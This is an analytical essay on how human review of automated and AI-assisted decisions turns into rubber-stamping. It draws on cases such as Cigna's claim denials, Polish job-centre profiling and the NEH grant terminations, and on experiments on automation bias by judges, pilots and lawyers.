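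HUD has to publish a notice when it repeals a regulation, but no American law requires it to mention that an AI system helped. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports increasing concern that using AI this way could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. A tenant could read HUD's stated reasons for a repeal without learning that an AI system had first flagged the regulation as not required by law.

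In *Administration is Violating Public's Right to Know How AI is Being Used*, Democracy Forward announces that it is suing HUD and the State Department for more records. In another case, HUD, the budget office and the government's personnel agency, OPM (2026), denied the group's allegations in a January filing, except for specific admissions. Both suits are about access to documents, so the judges may decide whether the public can see the prompt, but they won't decide whether SweetREX read the housing statutes correctly.

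## How does human review turn into rubber-stamping?

A housing official who clicked "agree" on SweetREX's review form left the same record whether or not they had read the statute. Customs approvals show just as little about how the broker reviewed a code. Zhang and colleagues' classifier gave the phone film the code for self-adhesive film. Suppose the film doesn't stick, so the code is wrong, and three brokers each approve it. The first has audited 500 of the software's codes for plastic film, found two errors, and now lets such codes through. The second reads the seller's listing, sees nothing about adhesive, and approves the code anyway because the software is usually right. The third approves it in a batch of fifty codes without opening any of them.

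The first broker's trust was justified because it came from evidence about this kind of product, though the outcome was unlucky. The second broker shows automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence from one's own examination that would have shown it to be wrong. The third broker is rubber-stamping, which means approving an output without examining any evidence, so the review could not have led to a different result.

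The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change, doesn't distinguish real review from rubber-stamping. Suppose a system produces 1,000 codes and 40 are wrong.

| What the reviewer does | Codes changed | Agreement with the system | Wrong codes at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 100% | 40 |
| Corrects half of the errors | 20 | 98% | 20 |
| Corrects every error | 40 | 96% | 0 |
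| Misses every error and spoils 20 correct codes | 20 | 98% | 60 |

A manager who sees that a reviewer agreed with the system 98 percent of the time can't tell whether the reviewer halved the number of errors or increased it by half. If the system had made no errors, even the most careful reviewer would have agreed with it every time. The agreement rate is informative only if the manager already knows how many outputs were wrong. The EU guidelines quoted in *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025) require oversight to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", but a token gesture can produce the same agreement rate as a real review.

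### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The time reviewers spend on each case can be better evidence of rubber-stamping. In 2023 The Capitol Forum and ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors used a system called PXDX to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

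PXDX was a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for each illness. Software compared claims with the list, and if a test didn't match the diagnosis, the claim went to a company doctor for denial on medical grounds. Former employees said the doctors signed these denials in batches without seeing the patients' records. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said.

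The 300,000 denials took 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or more than 70 doctors working full time for those two months. Three doctors accounted for over 264,000 of the denials. The cause was the design of the job, which gave the doctors neither the patient's file nor the time to read it. Automation bias can't be the main explanation, since nobody can weigh a file against a computer's answer in about a second.

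Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed the system, told ProPublica that reviewing a small claim properly could cost more than paying it, so Cigna had paid many of them. The duty to have a doctor review each denial had therefore protected patients with small bills even when no doctor looked at their claims. With batch signing, a doctor still signed the denials, but Cigna avoided most of the cost of reviewing them. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to turn down more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying, and to save about $2.4 million.

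Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created PXDX to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care. It said it was "incorrect" that doctors could reject claims without examining them, but declined to explain further. It's unclear how many claims the system approved, but Muney, who defends PXDX, said no doctor or nurse reviewed the claims. The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members in California have sued over the lack of individual review.

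Muney defends PXDX as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to deny. Trusting PXDX could be justified if someone had compared a sample of the denials with the patients' files. Appeals could not replace that check, because Cigna expected only 5 percent of people to appeal. If 40 denials in 1,000 were wrong and those patients appealed at that rate, Cigna would receive appeals for only two of the 40.

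Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no previous deficiency, although the test was meant to detect a deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The second doctor had apparently consulted the records, so giving reviewers more time doesn't guarantee an independent reading.

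Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard of how many PXDX cases they had handled. Under a target or ranking like this, a doctor who stops to read a file immediately falls behind, while a wrong denial is probably never discovered. The scorecards show that Cigna counted closed cases, but not that counting them made any doctor work faster.

### Time savings in Nevada

A language model can create time pressure in a less obvious way. In March 2026, Nevada's employment agency was preparing to use a Google tool to draft rulings on unemployment appeals. A referee, the state employee who hears the appeal, has to sign each ruling. According to the agency's estimates in The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*, the tool needs five minutes to produce a ruling and human review adds 10 to 30 minutes, while the work took from 10 minutes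 to several hours without AI.

A simple appeal that used to take 10 minutes would therefore take at least 15. The savings have to come from the long cases, where a referee must spend no more than half an hour checking a ruling that might once have taken hours to write. In its own account of the project (NASCIO, 2025), the state promises to cut response times by up to 75 percent. A referee who still spent two hours on difficult appeals would look like the reason the project was failing.

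Referees have a large advantage over Cigna's doctors because they conduct the hearing and know the evidence before they see the draft. Their approval also matters more than most, because a hurried approval may be hard to undo. *Speed, Accuracy, and Risk* (2024) cites the rule that a Nevada court reviewing the ruling may not replace the referee's view of the case with its own.

The contract with Google required a 90 percent success rate, defined as the share of decisions that state workers considered correct. The agency tested the tool on old appeals, where this measure is reasonable because referees had already decided those cases without the tool. It would work poorly once referees were signing the tool's drafts, since a referee who approved everything would give the tool a perfect score.

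### Poland's profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. Changing the software's result took more work than accepting it. According to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, a third of the unemployed people were put in the lowest profile. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska explain in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that this profile ruled out most forms of support and that nobody could appeal against it.

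Counsellors at the job centres could change a profile, but they did so in only 0.58 percent of cases. At that rate, a counsellor who profiled the average caseload of 234 people would have changed one or two results. Many counsellors knew they had this option, since 49.3 percent had used it at least once.

To change a profile, the counsellor had to type a justification that the ministry could later check, and the software displayed a highlighted warning that it registered all changes. Accepting the profile required no justification. In 2015, 69 percent of the interviews took four minutes or less, which left at most 15 seconds for each question the counsellor had to answer. If typing the justification also took four minutes, changing the profile would have doubled the time spent on that person. In its training materials, the ministry told counsellors they could change a profile if a person's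 attitude didn't match their answers, which treated an override mainly as a check on the claimant's honesty.

The figure of 0.58 percent still doesn't prove that the counsellors were rubber-stamping. If the software was wrong about 0.6 percent of people, the counsellors may have caught nearly every error, but if it was wrong about 20 percent, they caught at most 3 percent of the errors. The figure also leaves out the judgments they made before the software produced a result. One question about why the person had trouble finding work offered 22 answers, none of which was homelessness. Some counsellors ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person, while others ticked health problems or poor job-search skills. These choices affected the score, but the system didn't count them as overrides.

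So the counsellors were constantly interpreting people's circumstances, mostly in the part of the job where the software didn't require an explanation. *How Context Matters*, a later study of the same system, argues that research on human oversight has concentrated on people's cognitive limits and neglected their working conditions. It found that policy, organisation, professional standards and technology all shaped how well the Polish staff could supervise the software.

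### Who gets the blame for disagreeing?

The Polish rules made disagreement both more laborious and more visible, so the low override rate can't show which mattered more. British immigration officials face a similar imbalance when they use a Home Office tool that recommends immigration action, including in deportation cases. They have to explain why they reject a recommendation but not why they accept one, according to training materials obtained by Privacy International, a campaign group. The Home Office replied, in a statement quoted by the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations and sets no targets for accepting or rejecting them.

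Developers can learn from records of why officials overrode a system, but those records also identify one person as responsible for each override. An official who accepts a wrong recommendation is only partly responsible for the mistake, because the software produced it and others relied on it too. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) states that reviewers may avoid overriding an output because they fear the consequences if it later proves correct.

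The effect can be large even for a reviewer who judges the case well. Let q be the probability, in the reviewer's own opinion, that the system is wrong. Let B be the blame for a mistaken override and A the blame for a mistaken approval. A reviewer who only wants to avoid blame will override when qA is greater than (1 − q)B, which means when:

q > B/(A + B)

If a mistaken override and a mistaken approval bring equal blame, the reviewer overrides whenever the system is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, the reviewer overrides only when more than 80 percent sure that the system is wrong. Someone who is 70 percent sure that a code is wrong will therefore still approve it. Making this reviewer more aware of automation bias, as the EU's AI Act envisages, wouldn't change the decision, because they have already examined the case and reached a view.

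The direct evidence for this fear is weaker than the argument for it. The European Data Protection Supervisor illustrates it with the algorithm that set British school grades in 2020, but the outside advisers in that case had no power to change the algorithm, which is a different problem. The Polish case supports it better, because Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska name possible ministerial checks as one reason for counsellors' reluctance.

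### Rare errors and lost skills

A reviewer with enough time and nothing to fear may still miss errors because they are rare. If 40 in 1,000 codes are wrong, a broker who checks 50 a day sees two errors a day on average. If the software improves and only five in 1,000 are wrong, the same broker sees one every four days. At five minutes per check, finding each error now takes nearly 17 hours instead of about two, even if the broker never misses one. The broker's attention would understandably drift, and a manager would start to question the purpose of the checks.

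The best evidence here comes from aviation. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) cites research in which pilots' awareness generally declined as automation increased, and other work showing that skills fade when a machine takes over the task. It also describes the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot handed control to the pilots, and they failed to recover from a stall, although stall recovery is a basic flying skill. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbus planes.

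The comparison with pilots is limited because a broker doesn't have to take over within seconds. Fading attention could affect both jobs similarly, but loss of skill would happen more slowly in an office and would probably show first among new staff. A broker who classified goods by hand for ten years knows that the legal notes can exclude a heading that looks obvious. A trainee who has only approved the software's codes may never have had to open the notes, and so can't notice that the software has misread one. Both attention and skill depend partly on the employer, who decides how many codes in a row someone checks and whether they ever classify a product unaided.

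### When the system writes the file

Even an alert expert can miss an error if the facts that would reveal it aren't in the file. In 2024 the UK Home Office piloted a language model that summarised asylum interviews, and estimated that it could save decision-makers 23 minutes per case. According to *Asylum*, a Home Office written answer to Parliament, specialists checked every summary before the pilot used it and removed 9 percent as inaccurate or incomplete. Of the users who received the remaining summaries, 23 percent were not fully confident in them.

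In April 2026 the responsible minister told Parliament that decision-makers can't use the tool to decide a claim (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). That is true of the final decision, but according to a legal opinion reported by EIN, a British immigration-law information service, the tool creates new text for the decision-maker to consider instead of just organising the interview. If an applicant mentions once, late in a long interview, that the police came to a brother's house, and the summary leaves it out, the decision-maker can read the summary carefully and still decide the claim without that fact. To find it, they would have to read the transcript and lose most of the 23 minutes the summary saves.

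Human review can turn into rubber-stamping because of how the case file is designed, whatever the reviewer's attitude. Effort alone can't measure rubber-stamping, because a reviewer may spend half an hour on a case and never have a chance of reaching a different result from the AI's.

### A signature without a decision

In April 2025, more than 1,400 American scholars and organisations lost research grants through letters bearing the name of Michael McDonald, acting chairman of the National Endowment for the Humanities. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) describes how that happened. In that May ruling, McMahon, a federal judge in New York, held that the terminations were unconstitutional and that DOGE, which also built SweetREX, had no authority to carry them out.

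The agency's staff had already rated grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Justin Fox of DOGE gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that the staff had marked "not applicable" and asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI". The answer had to begin with yes or no and fit within 120 characters. Fox didn't define DEI and didn't know how ChatGPT interpreted it. ChatGPT classified a history of how the plastics industry influenced city building codes as DEI. It did the same for a project on digitising old medical books with movable flaps, on the grounds that it promoted "inclusivity in digitization efforts".

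Fox added these answers to the lists that went to McDonald, who didn't know ChatGPT had written them but noticed that some made no sense. He wrote to Fox on April 1 that a grant should continue where the stated reason showed no DEI component, but added, "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and a colleague rejected the recommendation. DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from an address outside the agency.

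*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as requiring both the competence and the authority to change an output. McDonald could recognise a bad reason, but in practice he had no authority to act on it. Cigna's doctors had the authority and the medical training but no patient file. Anyone who saw only the signed letters would have concluded that a responsible expert had decided each case.

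### The moral crumple zone

In court, the government argued that McDonald had made the final decision. If that argument had succeeded, he would have become what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can take the blame in the same way when an automated system fails, even though the operator had little control over what happened. This protects the system's reputation and its designers.

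One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps, and early news coverage blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on an indirect reading that was wrong. Managers had also ignored recurring problems with clogged filters. The coverage focused on the operators' mistakes and paid far less attention to the people who had made those mistakes likely.

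Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" concerns public blame after accidents rather than legal liability, so it needs some adjustment for paperwork. A pilot in a stalling plane has minutes to understand the problem, but a doctor who signs thousands of denials every month has plenty of time to object or resign. The idea fits a junior clerk who has to clear 400 tariff codes a day better than it fits the owner of the brokerage, who chose the software, set the clerk's quota and keeps the savings. If customs penalises the brokerage for a wrong code, the blame falls roughly on those who had control, but if the brokerage then fires the clerk, it shifts the blame to someone who had little control.

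Having a human reviewer can also protect a policy from criticism before anything goes wrong. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) argues that if people can't oversee algorithms, rules that require them to do so may reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their problems. An agency can answer almost any complaint about its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

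One argument for keeping a human reviewer is that a named person is still better than none. Elish accepts that it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the same way. A claimant who knows who signed a decision has someone to write to, and an official whose name is on it has some reason to read it before signing. In Poland, people couldn't appeal against their profile, and some didn't know they had one.

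Van Terheyden's experience suggests that the name on a letter matters less than the procedure behind it. A doctor had signed the denial letter, but Van Terheyden got his money only because his insurance plan allowed an outside review. McDonald's name on the grant letters was more useful, though not in the way intended. He had to testify under oath, and lawyers took him through the list one grant at a time. He said he hadn't typed the signature and that he disagreed with several of the reasons, which helped the judge establish that somebody else had made the decision.

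## What does the evidence show about automation bias in legal and compliance review?

Cigna's doctors had no patient files when they signed denials, and Michael McDonald had no real power to save a grant, so their cases can't show how far people trust a machine when they are free to check it. Experiments can test this by pairing a wrong recommendation with evidence that contradicts it and counting how many people still follow the recommendation. Researchers ran most of the published experiments before 2025, with simpler tools than language models, and few participants were applying a legal rule.

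### Errors in a flight simulator

The American psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in the 1990s with simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes two kinds of error. In an error of omission, people miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. For example, a customs officer might let through a falsely declared shipment because it has a low risk score. In an error of commission, people follow a wrong instruction from the machine without checking it, or even though other information contradicts it. An example is accepting the machine's code for self-adhesive film when the film doesn't stick.

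In one of Skitka's experiments, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed a button when a gauge went into the red or the plane passed a marker. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. Skitka told this group that the gauges were always accurate but the aid sometimes made mistakes. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

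On average, students with the aid missed 2.4 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.2 of them. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.9 of its six wrong instructions, although their other instruments showed the errors. Only one student followed none of the wrong instructions, and 23 percent followed all six.

These students guessed afterwards that the aid had been right about 81 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent, so a high opinion of the aid can't explain their errors. They probably looked at the gauges less often because the aid usually made checking unnecessary.

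The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to an average of 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for students without it. They gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer on the twelve where it failed. If students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, the benefit would have vanished once it failed on roughly 20 percent of events. Tariff classification involves the same trade-off, but the 20 percent threshold shouldn't be applied to it, because reading legal notes is a very different task from pressing a button.

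Professional pilots made such errors too. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues report in *Automation Bias* that making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful people are more likely to feel accountable. The pilots were also likely to "remember" seeing cues that had not been there. A broker could likewise be sincere but wrong in recalling the word "self-adhesive" from a seller's listing.

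### Does a machine's advice carry extra weight?

Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggested that people may be more likely to treat a model's answer as final than another person's. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested something close to this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants assessed teachers using a prediction of each teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence they had. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

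Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert in any of the three experiments, which tested 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants, respectively. This is good evidence against the idea that officials defer to a computer simply because it is a computer, at least for a prediction of this kind.

But the comparison can't show that people resist bad advice. If a third of participants had wrongly followed the algorithm and a third had wrongly followed the expert, the experiment would also have found no difference. The result is reassuring for a brokerage where software replaces a senior colleague's suggestions. It is less useful where brokers used to start from a blank form, because the software gives them advice they didn't have before.

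Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it agrees with what one already believes. In the second experiment, they varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a person. The civil servants in the third experiment didn't show this pattern. They took part shortly after a national scandal over childcare benefits, in which the tax authority had used an algorithm with discriminatory results, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't test any civil servants before the scandal for comparison.

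### Hiring and lending in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether people correct a biased system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in the summer of 2023, none of whom took part as a public official. Each saw twelve pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one from each pair. The applicants were real people who had already done timed sums or played a game in which they could repay a loan, and the professionals earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

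Gaudeul and colleagues randomly divided the professionals into three groups. The first worked without advice, the second saw grades from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the third saw grades from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men and Germans. The professionals knew which model they had, and those with the generic one had read a warning that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

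The professionals followed the two models equally often, but did not follow either very much. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the model. Researchers call this under-use of good advice algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias.

The models still affected who was chosen. Professionals without advice somewhat favoured women. Those advised by the fair model showed no gender preference, and those advised by the generic model favoured men. The generic model's advice also disadvantaged Italian applicants. A reviewer can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias, because each small influence pushes in the same direction.

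Gaudeul and colleagues found that people's own preferences influenced their choices equally with and without a model. They also write in their conclusion that professionals followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences, but this alone doesn't show selective adherence. A manager who prefers German applicants will agree more often with a pro-German model even without looking at its grades. To show selective adherence, a study needs evidence that the advice itself had more influence when it matched the person's view.

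EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the research centre's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports this for people with priorities other than fairness. The professionals earned money for choosing good performers, not for being fair, and the generic model was the more accurate of the two. The thirteen interviewed afterwards tended to put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. An official whose job was to find discriminatory recommendations might have done better.

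### When call screeners saw wrong scores

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania decided which reports of possible abuse to investigate, with help from a score that estimated the risk to the child. A software fault caused the system to display some wrong scores, which created something close to a natural experiment. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examines how the staff responded to the wrong scores.

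The staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had other information about each family. This is some of the most encouraging evidence for human review, because the staff were doing their real jobs and the errors were real.

It is hard to know how far the result extends. The call screeners could see information that didn't depend on the score, whereas a broker who reads only a model's summary of a product has no information about it that is independent of the model. A wildly wrong risk score may also be easier to notice than a tariff code that is wrong because of one legal note. The paper cites research in which complex tasks and time pressure increased over-reliance, and both are common in customs work.

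### Judges and risk scores

Judges have more independence than brokers or hotline staff, and they often depart from what a score recommends. Virginia judges see a score that predicts whether some people convicted of felonies will reoffend. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but also departed from its recommendations in systematic ways. The scores had no detectable benefit for public safety and did not detectably reduce imprisonment. Because the scores were not randomly assigned, Stevenson and Doleac inferred their effect from how sentencing changed when Virginia adopted them, which is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

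In a 2019 version of the paper, Stevenson and Doleac reported that judges were systematically lenient towards young defendants. Young people are rated high-risk because they reoffend more often, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. A judge who gives a shorter sentence to a nineteen-year-old with a bad score may understand the score and think that something else matters more. Treating every such departure as a failure to use the algorithm would assume that the risk of reoffending is all that should matter in sentencing.

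The evidence from Dane County, Wisconsin, is better because researchers randomised what the judge saw. At a first hearing after an arrest, the judge decides whether to release the person on a signed promise to return or to demand cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A separate formula turns the scores into a recommendation.

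*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial, in which staff calculated scores for every case but gave them to the judge only if the case number was even. The first analysis covered 1,891 cases. The judge released 705 people on a signature in each group, though the group without scores was slightly smaller. Judging by those totals, the scores made almost no difference.

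Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, instead measured how often the judge agreed with the recommendation. Agreement was 69.9 percent when the judge hadn't seen the recommendation and 75.5 percent when the judge had, a rise of 5.6 points. Allowing for chance, the true effect was probably between about 2 and 10 points. Their counts show how agreement could rise while the totals stayed the same.

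| Recommendation | Judge demanded cash bail without seeing it | Judge demanded cash bail after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signature | 14.9% | 11.4% |
| Cash bail | 43.3% | 51.6% |

The recommendation made the judge more lenient in some cases and stricter in others, and the changes roughly cancelled out. An agency that checked only whether its approval rate had changed would have missed the effect. The judge would have disagreed with the recommendation in about 30 percent of cases without seeing it, and seeing it removed a little under a fifth of those disagreements.

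### Did following the score improve the decisions?

This is hard to answer because nobody knows what a person who had to pay bail would have done without it. We can see the mistake of releasing someone on a signature who then misses court, but not the mistake of demanding bail from someone who would have turned up anyway.

Random assignment gets round this problem. The share of arrestees who would turn up if released on a signature should be about the same in both groups. If the judge releases fewer of these reliable people in one group, the judge must be demanding bail from more of them. The change in the total error rate is therefore:

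change in errors = (M₁ − M₀) − (T₁ − T₀)

In Imai and colleagues' counts, judges released someone who then missed court in 23.1 percent of all cases without scores and 23.3 percent of those with scores. They released someone who turned up in 51.6 percent of cases without scores and 51.1 percent of those with scores. Together, these differences imply about 0.8 percentage points more errors with the scores. The same calculation for new crimes gives about 1.7 points fewer. Chance could easily produce either figure, and Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no significant improvement in accuracy.

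So the judge followed the recommendation somewhat more often after seeing it, with no measurable benefit. This is compatible with mild automation bias but doesn't prove it. The judge may have corrected some mistakes and added as many others, and we can't tell from the trial which individual changes went against evidence in the file. Following the recommendation every time would have made results worse, because the recommendation alone was worse than the judge at predicting missed court dates and violent crime. Ben-Michael and colleagues also tried replacing the judge with a language model of the time, which did worse than the judge too.

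The trial may also understate how much the scores influenced the judge. The same judge saw scores in about half the cases, and could have learned which backgrounds tended to score high and used that knowledge in the other half. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses simulations based on the Dane County data to show how a trial's design can change the effect it measures. *Triage Score* (2026) uses data from a second randomised trial of the same tool, in Utah, to compare people alone, people with algorithms and algorithms alone.

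The Virginia and Dane County evidence shows that people do not always accept a machine's answer. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) drew that lesson from Kentucky as well as Virginia, writing that the effects of these tools depend on how judges use them. But brokers probably follow software more than judges do. A judge has a police affidavit and often hears from lawyers on both sides, and no manager counts how many cases the judge handles. A judge can also have a good legal reason to reject an accurate prediction, whereas a broker who rejects an accurate tariff code is making a mistake.

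### Lawyers working with language models

Research on lawyers involves newer tools. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, and co-authors published a randomised trial in 2025 in which 127 law students completed six realistic legal tasks. For each task, a student worked without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview model, or with Vincent AI, a research tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers. Both tools made the students considerably more productive on most tasks.

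Students who used o1-preview wrote deeper analysis, but their work also contained more invented material. Students who used Vincent AI submitted about as much of it as students without AI. The invented material left in the finished work counts as errors of commission, since the students could have checked it. But the graders saw only the finished work, so we don't know how much the models invented and can't calculate how often the students caught it.

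The trial also measured whether AI helps people produce legal work, which is a different question from whether they notice its mistakes. As in Skitka's experiment, a tool can help people even when they don't notice its mistakes. A quickly written, well-argued memo may get a good average grade despite one serious misreading that could lose the client the case.

No published trial seems to have given lawyers legal categories chosen by a 2026 language model, mixed in some wrong answers, and measured how many of the wrong ones the lawyers accepted. That experiment would most closely resemble a broker's review of tariff codes.

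### The record of invented citations

Much more visible evidence of over-reliance comes from the courts. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, has since built a public database of court decisions about material invented by AI. It held 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

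New cases fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin had logged 117 so far in the fourth quarter, which at that pace would end with about 200, though late additions could raise the total. He told Robert that better models and tools largely explained the decline, and that he didn't think there were many cases "all things considered".

Lee (2026) announced in October, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, that a separate British count had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases. These totals don't show that American lawyers are more careless than British ones. Charlotin told Robert that his coverage of the United States is particularly strong because its court information is easier to get.

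The totals don't give a rate of automation bias either, because several things determine how many cases enter a database:

C = F × h × m × d

F is the number of filings that people write with AI, and h is the share in which the AI invents a citation. m is the share of those inventions that the filer misses, and d is the share of the missed inventions that a court notices and the database records. Only m measures failure to check. The made-up figures below show how C can fall while m doubles.

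| | Earlier quarter | Later quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Filings written with AI | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Filings with an invented citation | 5,000 (5%) | 2,000 (1%) |
| Inventions the filer misses | 1,000 (20%) | 800 (40%) |
| Cases in the database | 400 (40%) | 320 (40%) |

The number of recorded cases falls by a fifth because the model invents less, even though people catch a smaller share of what it invents. This could happen because people have less reason to check a model that rarely makes things up. I don't know whether it happened in 2026, and the database can't settle the question. According to Charlotin's site, the database doesn't track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings, so it provides neither F nor the number of inventions that people caught.

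F has probably grown, at least among young lawyers. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a survey in which 96 percent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 percent a year earlier. Another survey Hicks cites found that most legal professionals use general-purpose AI tools at work.

There is some evidence about h. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that specialised legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. The researchers could calculate true rates because they knew how many questions they had asked. But these rates measure the software's errors, and the lawyers who used the tools may have caught most of them. The tools were also a different kind of product from the chatbots that people who filed hallucinated material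 were most often using, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

Most of the cases in Charlotin's database involve people representing themselves, as Hicks notes. They could have searched for a case to see whether it existed, but many couldn't have judged whether a real case supported their argument. Their mistakes therefore show more about access to lawyers than about how trained reviewers behave.

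Comparisons between groups of lawyers need the same caution. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* used the database to examine which lawyers had filed such material and found mostly solo practitioners and small firms. Without the number of AI-assisted filings from each group, we can't tell which group checks less well. Solo and small-firm lawyers may check less because they have nobody to help them, but many lawyers work alone or in small firms, and large firms may catch more fabrications before filing or use different tools.

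Invented citations are also among the easiest legal errors to detect. A computer can look up whether a case exists, but a real case that doesn't support the argument passes that test. If better models misread real cases instead of inventing them, the database could record fewer errors while the harm to clients stays the same.

### Customs brokers and other compliance staff

There is little evidence on automation bias among compliance staff. Trials in which customs brokers, anti-money-laundering analysts, tax inspectors or professional content reviewers check a machine's answers are hard to find. Customs research has mostly tested software and experts separately. Zhang and colleagues' audit comes closest to testing reliance, but no second expert judged the disputed codes without first seeing the language model's verdict, so we can't tell how much that verdict influenced the result.

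Some findings from other fields probably carry over. The students in Skitka's experiment stopped noticing problems that the aid didn't flag, even though the gauges were on the same screen. A broker has to open another document to find the seller's description, so brokers should be at least as tempted to skip it. Brokers do have more time than the students, who had ten seconds to respond when a gauge went into the red.

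Errors of omission may be a bigger danger in compliance than in most of the experiments. Software at a bank flags suspicious payments, and analysts examine the flagged ones. If nobody looks at the rest, the analysts will miss every criminal payment the software misses, however careful they are. American customs officers could face the same problem with the planned Detective Border.

With flagged payments, the greater risk may be the opposite of automation bias, in which analysts wrongly dismiss the system's alerts. If 50 of 1,000 alerts are genuine, an analyst who dismisses every alert will be right 95 percent of the time. After months of false alarms, the analyst may dismiss a genuine alert without reading it carefully. A broker whose tariff classifier is right 95 percent of the time learns to accept its answers instead. In both jobs, people make mistakes on unusual cases because they have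 learned from the usual ones.

The results on preferences may also matter in customs, where the importer wants a low duty. Brokers could accept a low-duty code quickly but look for faults in a high-duty one. Such selective adherence, driven by the client's interest, is plausible given the interviews in which professionals put their company first. An experiment to test this would have to vary the duty rate while keeping the product and the suggested code the same, and no such results seem to be available.

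I wouldn't assume that any effect found in the older studies would be the same size with a language model, which can add a page of legal argument where a risk score is only a number. A broker might find a fluent argument persuasive and stop checking, or might use it to find the note that reveals the mistake. The older studies don't show which is more common, because their tools didn't write arguments.

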